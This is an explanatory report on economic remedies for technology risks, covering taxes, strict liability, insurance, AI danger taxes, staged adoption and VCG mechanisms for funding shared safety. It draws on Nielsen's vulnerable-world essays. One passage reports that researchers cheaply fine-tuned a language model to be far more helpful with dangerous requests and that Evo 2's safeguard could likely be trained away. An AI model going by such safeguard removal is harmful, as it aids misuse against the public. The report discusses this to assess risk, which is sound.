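# Collective-action tools and provably beneficial surveillance as partial remedies for technological externalities

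## Why markets leave some technological risks unpaid for

A technological externality is a harm or benefit from a technology that falls on people outside the transaction that produced it. Suppose a factory sells dye to a clothing maker and both profit, but the factory's waste pollutes the drinking water of a village downstream. Neither company has a commercial reason to count the village's loss, so the price of the dye leaves it out, and the factory makes more dye and takes less care than it would if it had to pay for the damage. Similarly, a company that handles something dangerous weighs the harm it would suffer in an accident but not the harm to others.

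The usual remedies for technological externalities are taxes, liability and regulation. This report covers two more, both partial. Collective-action tools are rules and contracts that let many parties jointly pay for safety or commit to restraint when none would do so alone. Provably beneficial surveillance is monitoring that would prevent catastrophe while respecting liberal values, with limits enforced by its design rather than by trust in whoever runs it. The physicist Michael Nielsen coined the term "provably beneficial surveillance" and discussed the two ideas together in essays between 2023 and 2026.

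### Externalities, public goods and free-riding

The English economist Arthur Pigou gave the idea of an externality its standard form in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920). He compared what an activity yields to the person who does it with what it yields to society as a whole. In one of his examples, sparks from a railway engine set fire to the woods beside the track, and the railway earns money from tickets without paying for the damage.

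Safety often has a second awkward property, which Paul Samuelson described in "The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure" (1954). One person's use of it leaves no less for anyone else. Economists usually call such a good a public good if the supplier also cannot shut out people who have not paid. Clean air is a public good, and so is a lower chance of a pandemic. Suppose a public good costs *c*, and the people who would enjoy it value it at *b*₁, *b*₂ and so on. It is worth having whenever the sum of the *b*s exceeds *c*, but a person acting alone buys it only if their own *b* exceeds *c*, which is almost never true for a large and expensive good. Worse, each person does well to free-ride, which means understating what the good is worth to them and hoping that others will pay.

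Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that a large group with a common interest generally will not act on it unless someone compels its members or rewards them separately for joining in, contrary to what people had tended to assume. His reason was that each member bears the full burden of contributing but gets only a small share of the benefit. A collective action problem is a situation in which each party does best by not contributing, though all would be better off if all did.

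In a hypothetical example, five firms each run a plant where an accident would cost society 10,000, including 500 borne by the firm itself. Each firm can spend 10 on a precaution that lowers the chance of an accident at its plant by 0.3 percentage points. The precaution reduces society's expected losses by 0.003 × 10,000 = 30, but the firm's own by only 0.003 × 500 = 1.5. Because the precaution would cost each firm more than it saves the firm, none of the five pays for it, and society forgoes a net benefit of 5 × (30 − 10) = 100.

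None of the five firms is acting maliciously, and all of them may know the figures. A firm would pay voluntarily only if its share of the loss exceeded 10 ÷ 0.003, or about 3,333, which is a third of the total.

The remedy depends on who bears the other 9,500. If it all falls on the public, the five firms have no reason to bargain with one another, and someone has to represent the public's interest or offer the public's money. The firms would have a reason to bargain if they shared the loss. Suppose an accident at any one plant costs each of the five firms 1,000, because customers desert the whole industry. Each precaution is then worth 3 to each firm and 15 to the five together. If all of them pay, each spends 10 and gains 15, for a net gain of 5. But a firm that holds back while the other four pay gains 12 and spends nothing. Whatever the others do, paying costs a firm 10 and brings it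 3, so each holds back and all five gain nothing. This is a small example of Olson's problem, and a pact that bound all five firms would solve it.

### Market-supplied and non-market safety

Some safety requires no collective agreement because companies have good commercial reasons to provide it, as toaster makers do to protect their customers from electric shocks. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, calls this market-supplied safety and expects it to work well where a failure harms customers immediately and they can see what happened. It works badly where harm takes a long time to appear, or falls on third parties or on everyone together. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, uses the term "non-market safety" for the parts of safety that companies have no short-term commercial interest in supplying. Seat belts were once an example, since many car makers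 long opposed the laws that required them.

Nielsen's main example of the market making a technology safer is aviation. The de Havilland Comet, the world's first commercial jet, entered service in 1952 and suffered a series of fatal crashes. Its sales never recovered, and rival manufacturers studied the failures and built safer aircraft. Nielsen at first attributed the crashes to the Comet's square windows, whose corners supposedly cracked as the cabin expanded and contracted with each flight. On 16 March 2026 he published a correction saying that the square-window story is a myth based on a misreading of the accident report, though de Havilland did strengthen the cabin, the windows and other cut-outs against metal fatigue. The correction doesn't change his economic argument. By Nielsen's figure, airline deaths per passenger have fallen roughly 50-fold in 50 years, and he counts even the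 Boeing 737 MAX scandal as an example of the system working, because billion-dollar losses followed.

However, aviation is not a clean test of what markets do when left alone. Regulators certify aircraft and can ground fleets, and Nielsen himself allows that the market's successes often come with "a regulatory assist". He also describes asking the deputy head of safety at a major airline what single change he would make if he could make any. The man chose rear-facing passenger seats, which would be very slightly safer but which airlines will not fit because passengers hate them. Nielsen takes such a small wish as a sign of a strong appetite for safety. It is also a sign that a market supplies the safety its customers are willing to buy.

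Markets did not prevent the harm from asbestos. Its makers meant well and its benefits were obvious, but the illness took decades to appear, so the harms were easy to contest and customers could not punish sellers in time. With refrigerators, the market fixed one danger but not another. Early models used ammonia, which sometimes leaked and killed people. Customers could see that danger, and manufacturers promptly switched to chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). The new gases damaged the ozone layer, a harm so diffuse that scientists took decades to understand it, and governments had to end it by treaty, with the Vienna Convention and the Montreal Protocol. Du Pont, the largest maker of CFCs, also helped by eventually supporting the switch, having begun looking for substitutes more than a decade earlier.

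Fire is perhaps the most useful of these cases, because societies do pay for non-market fire safety, and on a huge scale. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, cites a National Fire Protection Association estimate that fire cost the United States about 1.9 per cent of its GDP in 2014, made up of $273 billion for protection and $55 billion in losses, or about five dollars of protection for every dollar of damage. Homeowners have private reasons to avoid a fire, but fires spread to neighbours, so the law imposes a code that many people dislike and few would follow in full if it were voluntary. The money goes on materials, building standards, alarms and fire brigades, and hardly any of it on making matches safer.

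### Why AI and other dual-use sciences fit the textbook badly

Petrol and cigarettes do harm roughly in proportion to how much of them people burn, so economists can begin to put a price on the harm from each litre or packet. Nielsen thinks AI is very different, because most uses of an AI system are harmless or good. AI is more like guns, which have both legitimate and dangerous uses. But people know roughly what a gun can do, and nobody can reliably estimate how much damage an AI system makes possible. He notes that physics between 1901 and 1932 seemed purely beneficial, yet it contained the ideas behind nuclear weapons. Sales of harmless early systems also fund later ones that may not be harmless, so even a blameless customer adds to the risk. These problems make it very hard to set a tax on the danger.

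He is mostly concerned with artificial superintelligence (ASI), a system that could learn to do nearly all intellectual work far better than people can. He expects much of the harm to stay hidden in the models for a long time, then arise as a side effect of collective progress that nobody can trace to a single seller.

In virus design, the same properties can be useful or dangerous. Gene therapies use modified viruses to carry working genes into a patient's cells, so their designers want viruses that infect human cells and escape the immune system. Those properties would also make a pathogen more dangerous. The Arc Institute tried to limit this danger in its genome model, Evo 2, by excluding from the training data all viruses that infect eukaryotes, the branch of life that includes people. As a result, the model performs very poorly on human viruses. But the institute released the model and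 its training code openly, and Nielsen thinks it nearly certain that further training could quickly undo the precaution, a possibility that the model's developers acknowledge. He reports no test of this on Evo 2. His evidence comes from language models. A group led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt spent a few hundred dollars on further training one and made it far more helpful with dangerous requests. Nielsen grants that the participants could have found the information in other ways, though more slowly.

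Companies do supply some safety. In 2016 Microsoft released a chatbot, Tay, that quickly learned racial slurs from its users, and the embarrassment gave other developers a strong reason to train such behaviour out of their systems. Nielsen classes most of this work, known as technical alignment, as market-supplied safety, because it makes a product that customers want. More contentiously, he claims that by making AI systems more attractive, alignment work speeds up the arrival of dangers that it does nothing to prevent. Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher and Nielsen's colleague at the Astera Institute, objected that if a single superintelligent system comes to dominate the world, keeping it aligned is the goal. Nielsen replied that alignment is a subsidiary goal, and one that companies will fund without help. His reply depends on how much alignment work companies find profitable, and he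 offers no measurement of that.

Nielsen uses the word "externality" with some reluctance, partly because it groups several different failures together. A market may undersupply safety because third parties bear the harm, but also because the harm is slow or hard to measure, because nobody can establish property rights in it, or because it damages a norm. His deeper objection is that the word implies an economist's assumption that money and prices are the main means by which people coordinate. Nielsen thinks the range of possible means is far wider. He points to coordination without money in ant colonies, whose workers do not attack the queen, and in wolf packs, which direct nearly all their lethal aggression outward. He is similarly careful about "public good", and says only that safety resembles one closely enough for the market to undersupply it. The economic terms are still useful for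 finding the gap between what a precaution is worth and what its buyer will pay, but less useful for listing everything that might close it.

### Recipes for ruin and the Vulnerable World Hypothesis

How much the gap matters depends on how bad the uncounted harm can get. Nielsen calls the worst case a recipe for ruin, meaning a simple, inexpensive set of steps that would let an individual or small group with ordinary education and resources do catastrophic damage to humanity. No one knows of such a recipe today. Nielsen treats fire as a sort of prototype, because one person can start a fire for nothing and cause billions of dollars of damage. The example counters the reason people often feel that no such recipe can exist, which is that large effects ought to need large efforts.

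Whether something is a recipe for ruin depends on its surroundings as well as on physics. A pathogen that would devastate one population may do almost no harm in one that has immunity. The order of inventions also matters, because a weapon is less of a threat if the defence against it already exists.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom had put a related idea in more general form in a paper of 2019. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, quotes his definition. The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point bring capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation moves far enough out of what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three parts:

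- States have limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot watch and intercept reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or a small group to carry out an illegal act, even one that more than 99 per cent of people strongly oppose.
- The world has limited capacity for global governance. It has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems or protect global commons, above all where states see vital security interests at stake.
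- Motivations are diverse. Many people and states act largely out of perceived self-interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

Bostrom's version is broader than Nielsen's because it includes devastating technologies that are expensive or difficult to make, such as a weapon that only states could build. Nielsen concentrates on the more extreme case of ruin at low cost. Bostrom's main example is also a low-cost case, in which physicists of the 1930s or 1940s find an easy way to make nuclear weapons. Nielsen shows with a rough calculation that the energy required doesn't rule this out: the energy of a one-kilotonne explosion, bought as electricity at five cents per kilowatt hour, would cost about $50,000. Real weapons are expensive for other reasons, and much of the world's protection today comes from the difficulty of making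 fissile material and from governments' control of it.

### Doubts about the premises

Nielsen takes the hypothesis seriously but treats its truth as an open question. He thinks someone will probably discover recipes for ruin one day. No experiment could confirm the hypothesis, because it is a claim about every technology humanity might ever reach. He contrasts it with a Friendly World Hypothesis, which holds that such capabilities are extremely unlikely to appear even if the semi-anarchic condition persists. A cheap invention that ended civilisation would refute the Friendly World Hypothesis, but too late for anyone to act on the result.

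So people rely on intuition, which depends on their training. Physicists and chemists have seen simple rules produce enormous surprises, such as nuclear chain reactions, while economists, in Nielsen's experience, have little sense of how much power matter contains. (He adds that physicists are often just as poor at economics.) Describing a recipe in detail would be the obvious way to prove the danger, but a responsible person will not do that. And any danger that people can already describe did not take superhuman intelligence to find. These obstacles to proof mean that a sceptic has to take a good deal on trust.

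One sceptical argument is that if catastrophe were easy to cause, chance would have caused it by now. People have used this reasoning to dismiss ice-nine, the fictional form of water in Kurt Vonnegut's *Cat's Cradle* that freezes all the water it touches. Nielsen answers that random natural processes have produced only a minuscule fraction of the possible arrangements of matter, whereas people who understand a subject can search it deliberately. I think most readers would agree that this refutes the sceptical argument but gives no positive reason to believe that a recipe for catastrophe exists.

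Another objection is that hardly anyone wants the world to end. Nielsen answers with the example of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some of them with real scientific expertise. Its leaders moved from predicting the apocalypse to trying to bring it about. According to the historian Charles Townshend, police raids found enough sarin, a nerve agent, to kill over four million people. The cult's attacks killed dozens and affected thousands. The case shows that the apocalyptic residual, the few people who do want the world to end, exists. It also shows that money, numbers and intent were not enough in the 1990s, so the argument also depends on the claim that better technology will supply the competence the cult lacked.

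Nielsen thinks the strongest objection is that societies adapt. Over the past four centuries technology gave individuals more and more power, yet violence between people fell. Governments dealt with the ozone hole. In 2024 scientists published a joint warning about mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules, which immune systems might fail to recognise. Those who had been working towards making them gave up the work. Nielsen accepts that handling problems as they arise has succeeded thousands of times, but he worries that if ASI finds new dangers much faster than before, defences that depend on laws and institutions may lag behind. Defence may also take more resources than attack. The historical record cannot show whether societies would adapt in time, because it consists of dangers that left people time to respond.

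In his latest essay, Nielsen asks how vulnerable the world is instead of treating its vulnerability as a true-or-false question. In 1900 the great powers could cause mayhem but not extinction. By 1960 they could plausibly threaten humanity's existence by using a sizeable fraction of the world's resources. By 2026, he argues, bioengineering had plausibly enabled smaller actors to cause world-changing destruction with far fewer resources. This claim is milder than Bostrom's and easier to defend, but it still justifies an interest in remedies, because a person can doubt that ruin is nearly inevitable and still think the world invests too little in protection against it.

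### Which remedy answers which weakness

Collective-action tools address weak governance. Firms and states often want the same outcome but fail to reach it because each gains by not contributing. Nielsen sees the race to build ASI this way, since everyone has an incentive to take part even though the result may devastate everyone. Rules that reward contributions, or that bind each party only if the others sign, take self-interest as given and try to use it. They don't require anyone's character to improve, but they do require parties who respond to incentives.

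Incentives do not deter what Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, the people who would cause mass destruction even if it badly harmed themselves. Monitoring could make up for weak policing by letting someone notice and stop a dangerous act before it is complete. Bostrom would accept near-universal surveillance by states if the danger were great enough. Nielsen's provably beneficial surveillance is an attempt to provide the protection without a police state.

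The two remedies address different problems. If one employee at one of the five plants wanted the accident to happen, an agreement among the firms to pay for every precaution on the list would give that employee no reason to stop. A camera in each plant might catch the saboteur, but it would not, by itself, give any of the five firms a reason to spend the 10.

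## Taxes and liability for dangers that are hard to price

Governments have two standard ways to give each of the five firms a reason to spend the 10. They can tax the firm in advance for the risk it imposes on other people, or make it pay for the harm afterwards. In theory, both work if the firm has the money and someone can estimate the cost of the harm reasonably well.

### Charging for the risk or for the harm

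A Pigouvian tax, named after Arthur Pigou, is a charge equal to the harm that one more unit of an activity does to others. For the five firms, the tax should apply to the chance of an accident. Suppose each plant has a 2 per cent chance of an accident in a given year, and the precaution would cut this to 1.7 per cent. An accident costs other people 9,500, so the right tax is 0.02 × 9,500 = 190 without the precaution and 0.017 × 9,500 = 161.50 with it. The precaution therefore saves a firm 28.50 in tax and 1.50 in expected losses of its own. The total saving of 30 equals the precaution's full value to society and exceeds its cost of 10, so the firm has reason to take it.

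Strict liability makes whoever causes a harm pay for it, however careful they were. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil gives the examples of a neighbour who blasts with dynamite and one who keeps a pet tiger. Under this rule, a firm that has an accident owes its victims 9,500 on top of its own loss of 500. The precaution is then worth 0.003 × 10,000 = 30 to the firm, the same as under the tax.

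To set the tax, officials have to estimate the chance of an accident at each plant and check whether the firm took the precaution. Under liability, a court only has to find out who caused an accident and how much damage it did, which is an advantage when a firm understands its plant better than any official could. But the court acts after the damage, and it cannot collect money that the firm doesn't have.

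### Firms that cannot pay

Suppose one of the firms has assets of only 1,000. An accident would bankrupt it, but it can't lose more than it owns, so the precaution is worth only 0.003 × 1,000 = 3 to the firm, and it declines to spend the 10. It would need assets of about 3,333 before strict liability changed its decision.

Lawyers call such a firm "judgment-proof". In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) applied the term to anyone who cannot pay the full amount they owe, and modeled how they behave. Under strict liability, they take less care the poorer they are, and below some level of assets they take none. They are also too willing to enter a dangerous business. In his example, an electricity company with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of damage, because the company would bear so little of it.

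Shavell found that a negligence rule does better on the first of these problems. Under negligence, a firm pays only if it took less care than the law requires, so taking enough care removes the liability instead of just making it less likely. Suppose the courts regard the precaution as part of due care. If the firm with assets of 1,000 skips it, the firm has a 2 per cent chance of losing everything, for an expected loss of 20. If it takes the precaution, it spends 10 and has a 1.7 per cent chance of losing 500, for a total expected loss of 18.50. It therefore takes the precaution, as would any firm with assets above 925.

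However, a negligence rule works only if a court knows what due care is. This is fairly easy to determine for a boiler, but much harder for a new technology whose developers disagree about which precautions matter. A careful firm also pays nothing for the accidents it still causes, so some firms stay in businesses that do more harm than good.

### Compulsory insurance

Insurance would let a firm with few assets pay large damages, but judgment-proof firms have little reason to buy it. Shavell describes someone with assets of $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. Seventy percent of the premium for full coverage would pay for losses this person would never have to bear. The obvious remedy is to make insurance compulsory, as most American states do for drivers.

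Compulsory insurance can have the same effect on the five firms as the tax. An insurer that charged only for expected losses and could see whether a firm had taken the precaution would set the premium at 190 without it and 161.50 with it. The premium replaces an unlikely, ruinous bill with a small, certain one that even the firm with 1,000 can afford. The insurer estimates the risk instead of officials, and it loses money if it gets the estimate wrong.

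But if the insurer can't see whether the firm took the precaution, it has to charge the same premium either way. The precaution then saves the firm only the 1.50 of its own expected losses, compared with 3 if it had no insurance. The firm skips the precaution in both cases, but compulsory insurance halves its financial incentive to take it. In Shavell's version, an electricity company worth $200 million has to buy $1 billion of cover for a nuclear plant, and responds by cutting back on safety inspections or staff training that the insurer can't observe.

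In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, Shavell (2005) compared compulsory insurance with a rule that bars anyone whose assets fall below a set level from a risky activity. Compulsory insurance is better when insurers can observe how careful people are, but the asset rule may be better when they can't, because it doesn't weaken anyone's incentive to be careful. The rule's drawback is that it excludes some people whose activity is worth the risk. For example, an accident at a chemical plant might do several million dollars of damage but be so unlikely that the expected loss is only $100,000. Requiring assets of $2 million would exclude owners who could easily pay for the expected loss. For this reason, the best minimum in Shavell's model is always lower than the full harm.

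He also considered extending liability to parent companies, regulating safety directly and threatening managers with prison. Each helps in some cases. Regulation, for example, can work even when those responsible couldn't pay for the harm, but the regulator has to know which precautions to demand. He suspected that a combination would work best.

Compulsory insurance is hard to apply to AI because insurers may not want to cover it. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, the economists Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) cite reports from 2025 that major insurers were trying to exclude AI-related liabilities from corporate policies. They see this as a sign of how uncertain the risks are and how much people disagree about them. If no insurer will sell a policy, requiring one amounts to a ban unless the government provides the cover.

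### Punitive damages for smaller accidents

Even a willing insurer could not cover the worst outcomes. Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes so large that nobody could compensate the victims. A developer worried only about lawsuits can ignore these catastrophes, because afterwards there might be no functioning court and there would certainly not be enough money to pay damages. He proposes that courts charge developers for the risk in advance, by adding punitive damages when a related but smaller accident happens.

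In a hypothetical example, a developer's carelessness creates a 1 in 100 chance each year of an accident that costs 1,000, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe that costs 10 million. The expected harm is 10 a year from the accident and 1,000 from the catastrophe, but ordinary liability makes the developer pay for little more than the 10. If a court adds punitive damages of 100,000 whenever the smaller accident happens, the developer expects to pay a further 0.01 × 100,000 = 1,000 a year, which gives it a financial reason to take both dangers seriously.

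This repair makes the judgment-proof problem smaller and easier to manage, because the developer needs 101,000 to cover its liability instead of 10 million. But the court has to estimate the probability and cost of a catastrophe that has never happened, and the danger is hard to tax because those estimates are so difficult to make.

Another difficulty is that a developer could prevent the small accidents and leave the catastrophe as likely as before. The lawsuits would stop, and the public would lose its warnings. Weil accepted this point in the discussion of his post *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. He would have the formula give heavy weight to how closely the two dangers are correlated, so that a developer pays most for accidents whose prevention would also make the catastrophe less likely. This is sensible in principle, but the court would have to estimate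 one more quantity without data.

American law would have to change in two ways because, in Weil's account, it generally requires people harmed by AI to prove negligence and tightly limits punitive damages. He is highly confident of that description but calls his own proposals much more controversial, though he says most objections come from people who doubt the catastrophic risk or the proposals' political feasibility. Some who take the risk seriously also disagree with him. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) replies to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who want liability mainly to fill gaps until proper regulation is in place. In February 2026 Weil was still arguing for liability as the central tool. Harvard College (2026) advertised a talk in which he would combine strict liability and punitive damages with insurance requirements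 that rise as a model's dangerous capabilities grow.

### An AI danger tax

Governments can collect a tax before any harm occurs, so it avoids the problem of bankrupt defendants who can't pay damages. Nielsen suggested in 2023 that governments might tax AI companies for harms such as misinformation and bias, including harms from the open models they release. He also raised the idea of a broader "AI danger tax" that would cover future harms, somewhat like a carbon tax. He recognized that the tax would miss some developers, because unfunded and perhaps anonymous groups might build harmful systems without a company to tax.

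When Nielsen returned to the idea in 2024, he was supportive but listed several objections. The most serious is that the danger is illegible, meaning that people cannot easily see it, agree on it or value it. He thinks the appropriate tax on a system able to wipe out humanity would be essentially unlimited, which in practice is a ban. Anyone who could identify such a system reliably enough to tax it could prohibit it instead.

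Official estimates of the damage from carbon dioxide vary widely, even though this harm is much easier to measure. By Nielsen's rough figures, the Obama administration put the damage from one tonne at about $50, the first Trump administration at less than $10 and the Biden administration at over $200. Party politics explains some of the range, but Nielsen is more struck by the fourfold gap between the two Democratic administrations.

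An error of that size would make the tax fail in the five-firm example. If officials put the harm to others at a quarter of its true value, or 2,375, the precaution is worth 0.003 × (2,375 + 500), or about 8.63, to each firm, so none will pay 10 for it. If they instead put the harm at four times its true value, or 38,000, each firm would be willing to spend up to 115.50 on a precaution worth 30 to society.

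Nielsen next considers the objection that a danger tax would make responsible users pay for the damage done by bad actors, just as alcohol taxes make moderate drinkers pay towards the cost of drunken crime. He thinks this objection is weaker for AI, since harmless sales also help fund riskier systems. He expects many in the industry to oppose the tax out of self-interest as well.

He still thinks the idea is worth pursuing as a partial solution, starting with narrow taxes on things like misinformation or security vulnerabilities, where people could learn how to set the rates. He wonders whether a randomly chosen jury might adjust the rates periodically, or whether a body could set them the way the Federal Reserve sets interest rates. Either method might protect the rate from a change of government, though it wouldn't identify the danger.

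### Taxing or delaying a technology whose risks are unknown

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models how a government should regulate a new technology while it is still learning about the danger. Each sector can keep an old technology or switch to the new one, which improves faster but may turn out to have very harmful uses. If it does, some of the sectors that have switched cannot switch back. Each year in which no such uses appear makes everybody a little more confident that none ever will, so the best policy in the model is to start with the safest sectors and add the others gradually.

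To estimate how gradually a new technology should be adopted, one model assumes a 20 per cent chance of a disaster, arriving after 20 years on average. The disaster would cause damage worth one to five times the output of each affected sector, and half the sectors that had adopted the technology would be unable to switch back. If the old technology grows at 2 per cent a year and the new one at 2.6 per cent, full adoption should take about 40 years. If the new one grows at 3.8 per cent, full adoption should take almost 60 years.

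A better technology should spread more slowly, but only if the damage it would do exceeds what it produces. The damage grows with the technology's power, while a short delay sacrifices little when most of the benefits lie far in the future. In sectors where the damage would be less than what the technology produces, faster growth is a reason to adopt it sooner.

Private firms switch too early in this model because they bear only part of the damage. The tax that would correct a firm's decision is

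tax = μλη(δ − γ)Q ÷ (ρ − g)

Here μ is the current probability that a disaster is coming at all, λ is the yearly rate at which it would then arrive, and η is the chance that the sector could not switch back. Q is the sector's output with the new technology. The damage would be δQ, of which the firm would bear γQ. Dividing by the discount rate ρ minus the growth rate g converts a growing stream of future damage into a present value.

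The formula's result depends heavily on numbers that nobody knows. Acemoglu and Lensman use a discount rate of 4 per cent and, in one illustration, assume that γ is the square root of δ. With growth of 2.6 per cent, the initial tax on a sector where δ is 5 is about 99 per cent of its output. With growth of 3.8 per cent, it is seven times as high. The forecast behind these growth rates put the gain from AI and other automation between 0.6 and 3.6 percentage points a year. The model requires growth to stay below the discount rate, so it does not work for the upper part of that range.

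A uniform tax rate would be simpler, but it cannot change the order in which sectors adopt the new technology. That matters when the most dangerous uses are also the most profitable, as disinformation might be for a social media company. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a government could improve on an unregulated market by barring the technology from the most dangerous sectors until a set date. Officials would need to know roughly which sectors are most dangerous, but they wouldn't need to price the danger.

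The case for delay also assumes that society learns about the risk equally fast whether or not anyone uses the technology. If people learn mainly by using it, they learn less by waiting. Guerreiro and colleagues cite work by the economist Joshua Gans showing that faster adoption can then be the better policy, as long as it is reversible.

In their own model, a tax can fail because the developer and the government disagree about the risk. Suppose one of the five firms has plenty of money but believes the precaution lowers the chance of an accident by 0.05 percentage points instead of 0.3. Even if it expects to pay for all the harm it causes, it values the precaution at 0.0005 × 10,000 = 5 and declines to take it. A government could raise the penalty to offset the firm's optimism, but only if it knew how optimistic the firm was, and firms have no reason to reveal that.

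Guerreiro and colleagues therefore prefer two-stage approval. A regulator first decides whether a developer may release a system at once or must test it on a limited group of users. After a test, the regulator uses the results to allow a wider release or order the developer to withdraw the system. In their model, this achieves the best outcome without anyone needing to know what the developer believes. Financial regulators already do something similar. In 2015, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority began letting firms test products on a limited number of customers, and more than 50 regulators have since adopted the approach. The economists also cite Project Glasswing, the restricted release of the Claude Mythos model that the AI company Anthropic announced in April 2026, as evidence that a developer may choose to test in this way. It is weaker evidence that developers will do so whenever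 the public would want them to, which they do not always do in the model.

Their recommendation has changed a good deal, which is a reason for caution about a paper that has not yet been peer reviewed. The first version, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023), concluded that neither regulatory approval nor compulsory testing was enough. It favoured compulsory testing combined with liability, which came close to the best outcome even when developers could not pay for all the harm. The newer scheme also relies on the regulator being able to stop a system after the test. That is possible while a company runs the model on its own computers, but once the company has published the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy, no regulator can recall them.

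## Mechanisms for funding shared safety

Governments can pay for protection against a danger instead of charging whoever creates it. To decide how much to buy, they need to know what the protection is worth to the people it would help, who often have reasons to mislead them. Mechanism design is the branch of economics that designs rules so that self-interested choices lead to a chosen outcome. Here, the chosen outcome is that a group buys protection whenever it is worth more than it costs.

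Suppose three countries are thinking of building a centre to monitor new pathogens. The centre costs 90 and is worth 60 to the first country, 35 to the second and 20 to the third. Its total value is 115, which is more than it costs, so they should build it. But each country knows only its own figure, and the obvious ways of finding out the other figures fail.

If each country pays in proportion to the value it states, and all answer honestly, the first country pays about 47. It could cut its bill to 35, and still get the centre, by claiming that the centre is worth only 35 to it. If the countries split the cost equally whatever they say, they can exaggerate without paying more. The first country, which would gain 30, might claim a value of 1,000, and the third, which would lose 10, might claim that the centre would do it harm. A majority vote would correctly approve the centre here, because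 two of the three countries would gain, but it doesn't account for how much each country would gain or lose. If the values were 100, 20 and 20, two of the three would vote against the centre even though it would be worth 140 in total.

### The pivotal mechanism

A rule is incentive compatible if everyone who takes part does best by telling the truth. In the strongest version, truth-telling is a dominant strategy, meaning that it is the best policy whatever the others say, so nobody has to guess what they will do. The pivotal mechanism has this property. It belongs to a family of rules that economists call Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanisms, after William Vickrey, who had the underlying idea in 1961, and Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves, who developed it in the early 1970s. It works as follows:

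1. The countries agree in advance how to split the cost, here 30 each. Each then reports what the centre is worth to it. Subtracting its share of the cost gives its net value.
2. They build the centre if the net values add up to zero or more.
3. A country is pivotal if the decision would have gone the other way without its report. A pivotal country pays an extra charge equal to the net loss that its report imposes on the others.

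If all three countries report honestly, the net values are 30, 5 and −10. They add up to 25, so the countries build the centre. Without the first country's report, the total would be −5 and they would not build it, so the first country is pivotal and pays an extra 5. Neither of the others is pivotal, because the total stays positive without either one's report.

| Country | Value | Share of cost | Extra charge | Gain or loss |
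|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60 | 30 | 5 | 25 |
| Second | 35 | 30 | 0 | 5 |
| Third | 20 | 30 | 0 | −10 |

To see why a country does best by reporting honestly, let *v* be its true net value and *R* the sum of the others' reported net values. If *R* is negative, the others would reject the centre. The country can overrule them by reporting a high enough value, but it then pays −*R*, which is worthwhile only if *v* + *R* is positive. An honest report overrules them in exactly those cases. If *R* is positive, the others would build the centre. The country can block it by reporting a low enough value, but it then pays *R*, which is worthwhile only if *v* + *R* is negative. An honest report blocks it in exactly those cases. The size of the charge depends only on the others' reports, so a country cannot lower it by misreporting its own value.

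For example, the first country pays the same 5 whether it reports a value of 50 or 500. To avoid the charge, it would have to report less than 35, and it would then lose the centre and its gain of 25. The third country could block the centre only by claiming that the centre would harm it by more than 5. It would then be pivotal and pay 35 to avoid a loss of 10.

### Why the charge cannot go back to the countries

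The countries need only 90 to build the centre, but they pay 95. Returning the extra 5 to them in equal parts of about 1.67 would give the third country a reason to lie, because the first country's charge depends on what the third country reports. If the third country claimed a value of 5 instead of 20, that charge would rise from 5 to 20, and the third country's refund would rise from 1.67 to 6.67.

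Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2018), in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods*, credit Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont with proving in the late 1970s that VCG mechanisms are the only ones that fund public goods efficiently and make honesty a dominant strategy. Green and Laffont also showed that no VCG mechanism balances its budget in every case, so no mechanism can guarantee all three properties.

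The reason is easiest to see with two countries, whose net values are *a* and *b*. To keep the first country honest, the rule has to give it the second country's gain or loss as well as its own. If they build the centre, the first country therefore receives *b* (or pays, if *b* is negative), plus an amount that depends only on the second country's report. The second country likewise receives *a*, plus an amount that depends only on the first country's report. For these payments always to cancel out, the total gain, which is *a* + *b* if they build and 0 if they don't, would have to be the sum of a part that depends only on *a* and a part that depends only on *b*. The gain when both values are 1, plus the gain when both are −1, would then equal the sum of the gains in the two mixed cases. But the first sum is 2 + 0 and the second is 0 + 0, so the payments can't always cancel out.

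A weaker standard avoids this problem. If honesty only has to be the best policy on average, given what each country expects the others to say, there are rules whose payments always balance. However, the designer then has to know what the countries expect of one another. The countries could also keep the stronger standard and give the 5 to an outsider who has no say in the decision. A town building a bridge can easily find such an outsider, but a danger to the whole world affects everyone, so the countries would have to ignore the interests of whomever they paid.

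### Why the third country would stay out

The third country's loss of 10 is a more serious problem than the missing 5. A national government can tax its citizens for things they don't want, but nobody can make a country join this scheme, and the third would do better to refuse. If it refuses, the other two must pay 45 each. The centre is still worth 95 to them together, so under the rule they should still build it, but the second country now loses 10 and refuses as well. The first country won't spend 90 on something worth 60 to it, so nobody builds the centre.

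A different split, with the countries paying 45, 28 and 17, would keep all three in because each would gain. But choosing those shares requires knowing in advance how much the centre is worth to each country, and if the shares depend on what countries report, each has a reason to understate that value. Buterin and colleagues, discussing a similar proposal for taxes, point out that almost any rule people consent to works well if someone already knows how much each of them benefits. Countries could base the shares on something visible, such as national income, but this helps only to the extent that income tracks what the centre is worth to them.

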